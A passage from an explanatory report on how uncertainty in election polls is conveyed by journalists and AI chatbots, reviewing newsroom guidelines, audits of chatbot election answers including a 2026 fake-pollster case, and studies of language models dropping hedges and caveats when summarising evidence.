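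Guidelines also differ on how prominent a poll may be. AP says a poll that previews an election must never be the lead, the headline or the only subject of a story. The BBC's referendum rules, as Press Gazette reported them, allowed a bulletin to lead on a voting poll only if the poll had prompted a story that deserved a headline itself and needed the figures to make sense. They also required journalists to write that polls "suggest" a result, never that they "show" it. ESRA would keep poor polls off the front page but let journalists feature regular, well-made surveys prominently. AP's ban is the simplest to apply, and it would have removed most of the dramatic Danish headlines if editors there had treated polls between elections as previews of the next one.

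### Do reporters follow the rules?

Reporters often leave out even basic facts about polls. *Mediernes formidling af meningsmålinger*, the study of 424 Danish articles, checked seven of the ESOMAR/WAPOR requirements and found that the articles met only about half. Denmark did not differ systematically from other countries.

Louwerse and van Dijk collected 13 earlier studies from ten countries. On average, 79% of news reports named the polling firm and 67% named whoever commissioned the poll. Half gave the dates of the interviews, 43% the sample size, 32% the question wording and 25% the margin of error. The rates varied widely between studies. A study of 37 Danish front-page articles found the margin in 84% of them, while a study of newspapers in Singapore found it in none. Spanish law requires reports to include the margin, but only 46% of reports there did.

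German reporters have become more likely to include margins of error when they report polls. Krause and Gahn, in *How powerful are polls in influencing election outcomes?*, cite a study that found margins for only 2% of the poll results in German media between 1980 and 2002. Before the 2021 election, 23% of reports included them, though often only in small print below the results or at the end.

Louwerse and van Dijk found no relationship between how much detail pollsters gave about a poll and how much appeared in the news. If reporters mostly passed on what pollsters gave them, fuller reports from pollsters should have produced fuller news stories. The study counted six items in each pollster's report and each news report: sample size, dates, sampling method, interview method, weighting and population. For each additional item from the pollster, the news report contained an estimated 0.01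 fewer items, with a standard error of 0.03. A sizeable effect is therefore unlikely, since even the top of the 95% range is only about one extra item in the news for every 20 from the pollster.

Most of the articles contained almost none of the six items. Among stories mainly about a poll, about 15% gave the sample size in 2010 and 2012, and none did in 2017. None mentioned weighting in any of the three years. But reporters usually passed on the uncertainty when the pollster put ranges in the headline figures. They seem to copy the headline figures and omit the small print, so adding to the small print is unlikely to help.

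Details about a poll also get lost as people pass it on. In Straight Arrow News' *Inside America's political polling problem* (2026), Ben Bogardus, who chairs the journalism department at Quinnipiac University, described how a poll released with full details of its methods becomes two sentences on social media. ESOMAR/WAPOR do not normally hold pollsters responsible for such second-hand reports, but they ask pollsters to correct misreporting that comes to their attention. A chatbot that relays a poll from a news story is also a second-hand reporter, and unless it looks up the original, it can include only the details in the story.

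### Do readers benefit?

Readers are unlikely to complain when a poll story breaks the guidelines. *Coverage of Public Opinion Polls* tested how 495 readers reacted to errors in such stories. The readers noticed errors only when these were very frequent, and many did not judge the stories differently because of them. This suggests that a newsroom can ignore the guidelines without losing its audience's respect, and that readers' opinions of a poll story are a poor measure of its accuracy. The errors may still do harm, because a reader who doesn't notice that a reported lead is unsupported will probably believe it.

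The evidence that disclosure helps readers is mixed. Louwerse and van Dijk describe an experiment by Wichmann (2010) that varied the number of facts about a poll's methods in a newspaper article. Readers took in and remembered the information better with four of AAPOR's items than with one, but eight overloaded them. The full ESOMAR/WAPOR list has nine items, so a reporter who printed all of it might leave readers knowing less than if the article had included only four. The short version for broadcasters is closer to the number that worked best. However, readers who remember a poll's dates and sponsor may still misjudge the poll, and the experiment doesn't show which four facts are best.

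There is direct evidence that poll readers respond to margins of error. Krause and Gahn ran a survey experiment in Germany in which all participants saw polling figures but only some saw the margins. They expected voters who saw the race as open to be more inclined to back one of the two largest parties, because their votes could affect which came first. In a close race, participants who saw the margins chose the two largest parties more often. The effect was evident when the poll came with an assessment explaining that the margins left the outcome open. Krause and Gahn conclude that mentioning the margin alone is not enough.

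Their result is good evidence that explaining the margin of error affects voters' decisions, but weaker evidence that it improves them. A voter who learns that a race is open can vote more strategically, but if one party is 80% likely to be ahead and a reporter calls the race wide open, the voter may just replace one mistaken belief with another. The experiment measured how people said they would vote, not how well they understood the poll. It supports explaining the margin in words, as AP does, but gives little support to the usual margin-of-error line at the end of an article.

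Journalists might worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments on a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They used figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, which are similar to poll material. People noticed the uncertainty when the text mentioned it, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This favours ranges over vague warnings. It is also weak evidence against "apparently leading" and "suggest", though the experiments did not test those phrases.

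Giving readers the probability that A is ahead could mislead them. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes (2020) found in *Projecting Confidence* that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the outcome, confused many of them and reduced turnout in their experiments. Natalie Jackson, a forecaster who gave Clinton a 98% chance in 2016, later concluded that marketing such forecasts to the general public is "at best a disservice", according to Poynter. Readers could mistake the 78% in the invented poll for A's chance of winning, or even for its share of the vote. These risks don't make the number wrong, but a reporter who uses it should put the two parties' shares beside it.

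The exact wording used to describe leads rests mostly on statistics and professional judgement. Arithmetic can't show whether readers take "slightly ahead" to mean a probability of 89% or 99%, roughly the range AP's middle step covers in that poll. None of these experiments compared AP's three phrases with one another or with "statistical tie".

Rules about context have a similar basis. Averaging four polls of 1,000 people each, instead of using one, cuts the margin of error on A's lead from 5.0 points to 2.5, although it doesn't remove any bias the polls share. This is a good reason to follow AP's advice to summarise several polls. The ban on poll headlines is a more purely editorial choice, based on the view that voters can change their minds and that even an accurate poll of today's opinion shouldn't dominate the news.

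## What have tests of chatbots found about their answers on polls?

Several organisations have tested how well chatbots answer voters' questions since 2023, but few have looked closely at polls. None seems to have counted how often a chatbot leaves out the margin of error or announces a lead that the poll can't support, as researchers have done for Danish and Dutch news. Of the two investigations that deal directly with polls, one found that in 2023 Microsoft's chatbot misquoted sources that had the right figures, and the other found that in 2026 several chatbots repeated polls that a firm had made up.

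### Bing Chat in 2023

*Generative AI and elections* (2023), by AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, is an audit of Microsoft's Bing Chat, since renamed Copilot. The chatbot searched the web and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write an answer from what it found. The two European organisations, which investigate algorithms, asked it about the October 2023 elections in Switzerland and in the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. Academics and journalists helped them draft questions about candidates, party positions, how to vote and poll results. From 21 August to 2 October, automated browsers with Swiss and German IP addresses submitted the questions as an ordinary voter might.

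The auditors wrote 3,515 prompts but used only 867 because Microsoft's checks against automated access kept interrupting them. They ran many of these repeatedly and collected 5,759 answers. Thirteen coders classified 1,374 of the answers as factual errors, evasions or accurate. An answer was a factual error if it contained a false statement. If it didn't, it was an evasion if it refused, changed the subject, challenged the question or carried a caveat, and accurate otherwise. About 30% of the answers were accurate, 39% were evasive and 31% contained a factual error.

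The audit counted an answer as evasive if it included a sentence saying that the information might change or be incomplete. An answer that gave the right poll figures and added that opinion could shift before election day could therefore be coded as evasive, while the same figures without the warning would be "absolutely accurate". The audit could detect wrong figures, but leaving out uncertainty would have improved a chatbot's score.

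The clearest error rate for a poll question alone comes from Bavaria, where the auditors asked about the latest polls 12 times and got 3 correct answers. The other nine played down some parties and made others look more likely to enter the state parliament than they were. With only 12 answers, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, even if the answers were independent of one another.

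The auditors also broke down the answers to poll questions in all three elections by cited website. Factual errors appeared in 81% of the 26 answers that cited dawum.de, a German poll aggregator, and in 42% of the 40 that cited English-language Wikipedia. The breakdown covers only websites that appeared in at least ten faulty answers, so it probably makes the chatbot look worse on polls than it was. The gap between the two sites may be due more to language than to the sites themselves, since 37% of all German answers contained errors, compared with 20% of English ones.

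On 8 September, Bing Chat was asked in German what the last three polls showed about the Bavarian election. A few weeks earlier, Hubert Aiwanger, leader of the Freie Wähler party and the state's deputy prime minister, had faced allegations that he distributed an antisemitic leaflet as a schoolboy. Bing Chat put the party at 6.7% and said its support had dropped markedly after the affair, when it had actually risen.

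AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT and Co*, an early account of the findings, reports that Bing Chat gave an even lower figure four days later, on 12 September. The chatbot put the Freie Wähler at 4%, when polls had the party between 12% and 17%. A party needs 5% to enter the Bavarian parliament, so a voter who believed the answer might have thought a vote for the Freie Wähler would be wasted.

Bing Chat may have got the 6.7% by averaging three real polls that were out of date. The answer gave percentages for seven parties and "others", and every one of them ended in .0, .3 or .7, as averages of three whole numbers do. Readers couldn't tell, because the answer didn't name the polling firms or give the polls' dates or margins of error. The claim that the scandal had hurt the party is harder to excuse, because the party's support had risen. This error goes further than that of the Swedish newspapers,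 which explained changes that could have been noise.

The auditors also found errors when the chatbot had a good source. Its numbers often differed from those on the page it linked to, and it sometimes ranked the parties in a different order. The auditors didn't report how often the order differed. Some answers mixed numbers from several sources without allowing for the usual differences between pollsters. Another answer, in French, told a Swiss voter which two parties were leading and which two were falling, but gave no percentages.

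The auditors told Microsoft about the Bavarian question before publishing their first results, and the company replied that it had corrected some of the answers. The auditors then asked the question twice more, and both answers gave the right figures. At the old success rate of 3 in 12, two right answers in a row would happen about 6% of the time, so the chatbot had probably improved on this question. But Microsoft had seen the question, so the two answers are poor evidence of how the chatbot handles other polls.

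*Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) describes a much larger follow-up before three more German state elections. AlgorithmWatch and a partner, CASM Technology, put 512 prompts to Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and analysed 107,021 answers. This time they could class an answer as both accurate and cautious, which is a better way to handle caveats. However, they classed an answer as incomplete if it flagged its poll results as out of date but didn't give newer ones. Marsh doesn't give a separate error rate for polls.

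A third report in the series, AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, credits the research with making Copilot's safeguards in German much more reliable. Many of the safeguards in the 2024 tests blocked election questions altogether, which keeps a chatbot from misquoting polls but also keeps voters from learning anything about them. The models in all these tests are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current chatbots.

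### A fake pollster in 2026

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted on X that it had fabricated nearly all of its data. It had appeared in June with a poll of the Louisiana Senate primary and published a series of general election polls through the autumn. It called the polls an experiment to see how easily people would take a made-up polling firm seriously. According to *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026), Wedgewood claimed that one poll, in Nebraska, was genuine. Donors had paid for it, including the head of data science at a poll aggregator.

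Wedgewood had fooled people who check pollsters for a living. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, say their aggregator, FiftyPlusOne, asked who ran the firm, confirmed that one of the two people it named had worked in polling, and reviewed its account of its methods. The *New York Times* asked how Wedgewood drew and weighted its samples and who funded it, and received answers. Greene (2026), in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates*, reports that the *Times* cited about 15 Wedgewood polls between June and October. Newsweek, MS NOW and Politico also used the firm's data.

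FiftyPlusOne uncovered the fraud after Wedgewood sent it raw survey data on 15 October. By then the fake numbers may have done some damage. Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat who withdrew from a primary in Michigan, said donations dried up after a Wedgewood poll in late June put her in single digits.

A cruder fake pollster, Median Strategies, had failed earlier in the year. PBS News reported that the main aggregators never included its polls because it hadn't disclosed who ran it and didn't reply when the *Times* and FiftyPlusOne asked. Journalists' rules for dropping a poll when the pollster won't supply basic facts work well against a firm that keeps quiet, but Wedgewood supplied false information.

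*FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, draws on a project in which the group put common voter questions about 63 competitive races to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, ordinary Google Search and Google's AI Mode. By 20 October the project had gathered 151,872 answers. After Wedgewood's admission, the group searched them and found 869 that quoted a Wedgewood poll. Those answers covered 15 of the 63 races and appeared on 83 of the 85 days of data collection.

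The group looked more closely at 122 answers about the Georgia races. Of these, 34 presented the Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and 23 gave the sample size. None of the answers the group reviewed questioned the pollster. If all 122 quoted a Wedgewood poll, as the group's wording suggests, 99 left out the sample size, which is the closest any of these audits came to measuring omitted uncertainty. It is an odd test case, though, because giving the sample size of a fabricated poll only makes it look more credible.

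### How the fake polls reached the answers

None of the citations in the collection led to Wedgewood's own website. The figures came through poll aggregators, and all but 72 of the 869 answers cited at least one of eight such sites. 270toWin appeared in 481 answers, Pollsmax in 465 and RealClearPolling in 261. The other five, including FiftyPlusOne, which later exposed the fraud, appeared between 97 and 144 times each.

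The eight sites had all listed the same fake poll, so citing more than one of them added no evidence that the result was real. The 797 answers that cited at least one of the sites contained 1,854 such citations, an average of about 2.3 per answer. Readers who see the same result credited to two or three respectable websites will probably think that each has confirmed it, which could easily give them false confidence.

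Copilot repeated the fake figures most often, in 298 answers, followed by ChatGPT with 258, Claude with 147, Perplexity with 79, ordinary Google results with 41, Google AI Mode with 33 and Gemini with 13. To compare the platforms' reliability, we would need to divide each count by the number of answers in which that platform quoted any poll of a race that Wedgewood had polled. The group hasn't published those numbers.

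The denominator matters. If Copilot had quoted polls in 3,000 such answers and Gemini in only 100, Copilot would have repeated a fake in 10% of them and Gemini in 13%, making Gemini less reliable despite its much lower count. Gemini may have quoted polls less often than Copilot. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that Gemini often declined to answer in tests before the 2024 British election. If it was still more reluctant than its rivals in 2026, it would have had fewer chances to repeat a fake poll.

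The overall figure of 0.6% (869 out of 151,872) has the same flaw. Many of the questions were about candidates' backgrounds, their policies or the voting rules, so a chatbot had no reason to mention a poll in reply. For most of the races, no answers contained Wedgewood figures. Among answers that quoted polls in the 15 affected races, the share must have been higher, perhaps much higher.

### Bad relays and bad polls

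The Bing Chat audit mostly found bad relays of good polls. The right figures were on the linked page and the chatbot changed them. The Wedgewood answers look like faithful relays of a bad poll, because the chatbots apparently repeated what the aggregators had published. ("Apparently", because the group didn't say whether it compared the quoted figures with Wedgewood's. Some of the 869 answers could have misquoted a fake poll.)

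You can catch a chatbot's errors in relaying a poll by comparing its answer with the source. That check will miss fake polls, though, and a faithful relay of a Wedgewood poll would pass because every number would match. To catch a bad poll, you need to know something about the pollster, such as its record in past elections or whether other firms are getting similar results. An evaluation that only compares answers with the truth will count the pollster's errors against the chatbot.

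It seems unfair to expect chatbots to have spotted the fraud before 20 October, since professional aggregators hadn't. But they could have limited the harm by telling users that Wedgewood was a new firm with no election record. They could also have reported an average, in line with the Associated Press's advice to summarise several recent polls. A fake poll that is wrong about the lead by 10 points moves an average of five equally weighted polls by 2 points. The 34 Georgia answers that presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey gave its error much more prominence.

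Chatbot answers are also harder to correct. The *Times* removed the polls from its stories and published an editor's note, and Decision Desk HQ deleted 17 Wedgewood polls from its averages. But someone who asked a chatbot about Georgia in September has no page to check for a correction. Innovating for the Public Good argues that chatbots will keep repeating a fake number until the sites they draw on change. That is plausible, but the group's data stop on the day of the admission, so they can't show how quickly the polls disappeared from new answers. Its final report, planned for early November, could settle this with more than 300,000 answers collected through Election Day.

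### Audits that didn't single out polls

The group's other results, which often appear in discussions of chatbots and elections, are mainly about voting rules. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or out of date. In 5.9%, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all types of question, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Gardner gives no separate rate for questions about who was likely to win, which are the most likely to bring up polls.

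Claude was wrong or out of date in one in three answers on voting rules, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. On the fake polls, Claude made fewer errors than either Copilot or ChatGPT. The comparison is weak because the denominators are missing, but there is no obvious reason to expect a chatbot that gets registration deadlines wrong to misreport polls as well.

Error rates vary considerably even among audits of voting information. States United's *AI and Elections* tested Google's AI and ChatGPT on voters' questions in swing states. CyberScoop reports that 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained factual errors in 2025, and that both rates fell to zero in a 2026 test in three states. Gardner's error rate of one in ten for ChatGPT is also from 2026. The two groups asked different questions in different places, which may account for the gap. ISD's *Chatbots and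 the Ballot Box* (2026) also focused on eligibility, procedures and safeguards. It assessed whether six models gave accurate and current answers, how they handled doubtful claims, what they cited and whether they did worse in Spanish. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, covered both false voting information and chatbots that recommend candidates.

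The company Forum AI had experts judge answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. About 36% contained a factual error, although for Grok it was nearly 52%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). More than half of the election answers must therefore have failed without containing a factual error. These figures cover all the election questions, with no separate results for those about polls.

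Sarah Cen and colleagues collected a far larger set of about 16 million answers during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They tracked which traits models associated with each candidate, such as "competent" or "charismatic", and how these changed during the campaign (Fortune, 2025). They left comparisons with real polls for later work, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compares models' predictions of how many people view Kamala Harris and Donald Trump favourably with five randomly chosen polls. This tests prediction, and a model that estimates Harris's popularity well could still misquote the poll that a user asks about.

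A low rate of factual errors wouldn't show that chatbots relay polls accurately either. A coder can look up the correct date of a registration deadline. But a coder who checked only the numbers in an answer about a poll would probably accept "Party A has overtaken party B, by 34% to 32%", a claim that the invented poll can't support.

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, call for continuous monitoring of how AI systems handle politics, and the Wedgewood case supports their argument. Innovating for the Public Good could trace the fake polls only because it had started saving chatbot answers three months before anyone knew to look for such polls. Researchers could also use that archive to count unsupported claims. They could find every answer that reports a lead, then count how many of those answers give a margin of error and how many of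 the leads exceed it.

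## Do models drop uncertainty when they summarise evidence?

The chatbot audits don't show how often models drop the margin of error from a poll. Researchers have measured something similar, though not with polls. They used scientific and medical texts, which also report findings and the limits on them. They gave the model the text directly, so a bad web search can't explain the errors.

### Conclusions broader than the source

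Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on papers from journals such as *Nature* and the *Lancet*. They collected 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles.

They then classed the conclusions in each text as restricted or generalised. A conclusion was generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one abstract reported that patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement had more blood clots within 90 days than those who took enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 summarised this as enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations, leaving out the 90-day period.

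Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained one, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
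| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model they tried it on except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the abstracts, the request roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. The researchers can only guess why.

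They also report that Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, and recommend Claude for summarising science. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40 summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 in 41, but only ChatGPT-4.5's difference from the abstracts was significant at the usual 5% level.

For the full articles, the study compared summaries by three of the companies' models with summaries that medical experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries generalised about as often as the articles did. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to do so, but this is a ratio of odds. If half of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did, or about 1.7 times as many.

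You can't carry these rates over to polls, because the purpose of a poll is to generalise. If a poll found that "more respondents chose A than B", a summary saying "Party A is ahead of party B" would count as generalised, but whether it is a mistake depends on the margin of error. Peters and Chin-Yee measured departures from the source and didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified. Grawitch pointed out in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what you think summaries are for. But a reader of almost any summary needs to know about limits like the 90 days, which the models often cut.

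### Hedges lost in rewriting

A summary can keep the scope of a claim but make it sound more certain, for instance by turning "may" into "does". Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*, were among the first to ask how faithfully models' summaries convey the uncertainty in their sources. No one seems to have repeated the Peters and Chin-Yee experiment with newer models, but two studies from June 2026 directly measured the loss of hedging in summaries.

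Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and asked them either to paraphrase each one or to rewrite it as a *New York Times* journalist would. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more confident, without being told which was which. Its judgements matched the average view of 129 human raters better than a typical rater's did, although the raters often disagreed with one another.

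The five models in the main test changed the level of certainty in 38% to 64% of paraphrases and 44% to 75% of news versions. By the same measure, human journalists changed it in 24% of their own stories about these findings. The journalists had more to work with than one sentence, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Three of the five models raised certainty clearly more often than they lowered it.

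Larger models also changed the certainty of many news versions, but not always in the same direction. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised it in 50% of versions and lowered it in 20%, and Claude Opus 4.7 raised it in 32% and lowered it in 24%. GPT-5.4 more often lowered it (31%) than raised it (15%). Most of the changes were small. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear differences, the rate for the five main models fell to between 4% and 16%.

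Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, examined 1,200 clinical documents containing phrases like "possible pneumonia". They asked three models to summarise each document for another clinician or rewrite it for a patient. In the summaries for clinicians, the models mentioned about half of the conditions and kept the original level of certainty for 43% to 46% of those, so less than a quarter of all the conditions appeared with their original certainty. Of the conditions they mentioned, the models presented about two in five as definite. This is more worrying than the omissions, since a summary has to leave things out.

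The two studies' results on medical text differ less than they first appear to. When Belem and colleagues had models rewrite whole radiology reports, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of the sentences, but most sentences in a radiology report are plain descriptions that express no doubt. When they tested the least certain radiology sentences one at a time, the models raised certainty in 25% to 30% of them. That is much closer to the result from Du and colleagues. Their figure isn't a pure measure of lost doubt either, because about a third of their statements were firm denials such as "no pneumonia".

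Asking models specifically to preserve uncertainty helped in both studies. In the summaries for clinicians, it raised the share of conditions with the right level of certainty to 56–63%. Belem and colleagues added instructions one at a time. Telling models to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate lowered the share of paraphrases with raised certainty only from 26.7% to 24.6%. Then adding "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text" lowered it to 19.4%. A specific instruction therefore seems safer than a general request for accuracy, although the general one did no harm here.

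The advice on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, is less settled. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting it to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, while Belem and colleagues found that a zero temperature made changes in certainty more common. The two studies measured different errors on different models, so both results could be right.

Studies that use a model as the judge may also miss some of the losses. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always", and asked four models whether the passage still had the same meaning. When the rest of the passage stayed the same, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 altered passages. When another model had reworded everything around the altered sentence, it approved 60 of 77. In one case it described the change as a "minor 'often'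 to 'always' shift" and still approved the passage. A checklist covering changes in certainty and frequency cut its mistakes to 1 in 78. Belem and colleagues asked their judge about certainty alone, which should make it less prone to this problem.

### Does a shorter answer lose more?

In the study by Belem and colleagues, shorter rewrites were more likely to sound overconfident, presumably because words like "may" are easy to cut. But even when a news version was within one word of the original's length, several models raised certainty in about half of the cases.

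Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, varied the word limit more directly. The experiment imitated how an AI agent condenses notes in its memory to save space. When a model had one or two sentences to store a single short note, it lost nothing. Kwon then gave it eight notes and a limit of 25 or 12 words for all of them together.

Under those tight limits, both models kept caveats more often when they were in a labelled field than when they were in brackets. Kwon wrote each of 60 claims twice, once with the caveat in brackets, such as "(unconfirmed)", and once with it in a labelled field. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 30% of the labelled caveats and 14% of the bracketed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 56% of the labelled caveats and 41% of the bracketed ones. Making the bracketed caveat longer didn't help.

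A model can also drop the whole claim, which is less misleading than stating it without its caveat. With the 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28% of the bracketed claims as plain fact, compared with 11% of the labelled ones.

Summaries can lose some kinds of hedge more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese YouTube videos. Conversational hedges became rarer, while formal ones became slightly more frequent relative to the length of the text. A summary can therefore sound careful after losing much of the speaker's hesitation.

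Repeated rewriting can make claims sound more certain even when the length stays constant. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of radiology sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and finally "are present". For scientific sentences, nearly all the change came in the first round.

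A poll passes from the pollster to a news story to a chatbot, so which version the chatbot reads could matter as much as how it summarises that version. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study tested only one model.

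### Turning numbers into words

A chatbot may also replace a number with a word, such as "likely". In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) compared the probabilities that models attached to 17 such expressions with those given by 123 people in a survey. GPT-4 differed from people on 12 of them. Its median answer was 15 percentage points away from theirs for "likely" and 10 for "probable", but matched for "almost certain" and "about even".

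Summarising a poll requires the reverse step, from data to words. Tang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 samples of numbers and a choice of phrases. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked whether the next would "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" be below 99. Twelve of the 20 were below 99, so the best answer is around "maybe" or "likely". GPT-4 did better than chance but often gave the same phrase even when the probability had changed. Asking it to reason step by step helped little.

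GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may well do better, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still had trouble with the middle of the scale when Du and colleagues asked it to classify medical phrases. It was right about 78% of the time overall, and weakest at recognising "possible". Close election races tend to fall in that middle range. In the invented poll, party A's 2-point lead means there is a 78% chance that A is ahead. To choose a phrase that reflects this, the chatbot would first have to calculate the probability from the shares and the sample size.

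*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research by Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the user sounded anxious or the situation was severe. If that applies to polls, models would be less likely to tell a worried voter how uncertain the race is.

### The source's uncertainty and the model's own

Much of the research on uncertainty in language models is about whether a model signals that its own answer might be wrong, which is a different problem from whether it keeps the uncertainty in evidence it summarises. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), for example, looks at phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" and "to the best of my recollection". According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), earlier work by Yona and colleagues showed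 that models' hedges often fail to match their internal confidence.

A chatbot that expressed its own confidence perfectly could still relay polls badly. Suppose it has the invented poll open and reads that A is on 34% and B on 32%. It should be almost certain that these are the published figures, so it would state them without hedging, but it might leave out the 5-point margin on the lead. A chatbot might also be unsure whether it has remembered a poll correctly, even though the poll had a huge sample and a small margin.

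Adding a general hedge doesn't fix this. "Party A may be ahead" could mean that the chatbot isn't sure what the poll found, or that the poll can't settle who is ahead. The user should check the source in the first case and wait for more polls in the second.

There is also some evidence that a model's own uncertainty about a claim has little to do with how it changes the claim's wording. Belem and colleagues asked models how strongly they believed each scientific claim, and found almost no relationship between the answer and whether the model had made the claim sound more or less certain when rewriting it.

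### Would a margin of error survive?

These studies measured changes in wording and scope. None counted how often a model kept a confidence interval or a margin of error, so any conclusion about polls is an inference from their results.

Models may change the certainty of poll results less than that of general scientific claims. A poll result is a specific observation, with a date and a number of interviews, so it is more like a radiology finding, and Belem and colleagues found fewer changes in certainty with radiology findings than with scientific claims. They suggest that a model has probably seen similar scientific claims in its training data and falls back on familiar, more confident phrasing, though they haven't shown that this is the cause.

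A less encouraging difference is that poll figures contain no hedge. In "X may cause Y", the doubt is part of the claim, so a close paraphrase will tend to keep it. "A 34%, B 32%" is a flat statement, and the margin of error appears elsewhere, often at the bottom of the page. A test that checks for changed wording would therefore miss the omission of the margin.

The standard wording of the margin of error could make models more or less likely to keep it. "Margin of error: 3.1 points" looks like one of Kwon's labelled fields, which were kept under tight length limits more often than remarks in brackets. But Haiku usually left even the labelled caveats out of its notes, and a line that appears in nearly the same words under every poll is an obvious thing to cut. Dutch reporters usually cut it too. Chatbots will probably keep the margin when they write a paragraph and drop it when the user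 wants one sentence, as people asking who is ahead often do.

A chatbot that works from news stories may not be given a margin of error, since most of the Danish articles didn't mention uncertainty. Telling it to preserve the source's uncertainty would then have no effect. It would have to find the pollster's release or, if the story gives the sample size, calculate the margin itself.

Even a chatbot that keeps the margin could still announce a lead that falls inside it, as American television reporters did in 2000.

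## Do models reorder close results or invent precision?

A poll can estimate every party's share fairly well and still put the parties in the wrong order. Pollsters publish a margin of error for the shares but rarely anything similar for the order, so the table a chatbot copies doesn't show that the ranking is uncertain.

### Why a ranking is less certain than the figures behind it

In the invented poll, party A is on 34%, B on 32%, C on 12% and D on 11%. B's 20-point lead over C is beyond doubt, so the published order is right if A is truly ahead of B and C is truly ahead of D. If sampling error is the only source of error and we have no prior view, the probability is 78% for the first pair and 75% for the second. The sampling errors in the two gaps are almost independent, so multiplying these gives the probability that the whole order is right, about 58%. Doubling the margins of error,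 as a rough allowance for total error, lowers this to about 41%.

Longer lists are less likely to be relayed entirely in the right order. If a poll has five close pairs, each with a 75% chance of being in the right order, the whole list has only a 24% chance of being right.

Statisticians found this problem in school league tables. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, warned that ranks are "particularly sensitive to sampling variability". They compared 75 schools and colleges on A-level results, the exams British students take at about 18, after adjusting for the students' earlier grades. For about two-thirds of the pairs of schools, the data couldn't show which was better. They thought a ranking could help identify a few schools at the extremes for closer study, but couldn't support a verdict on any one school.

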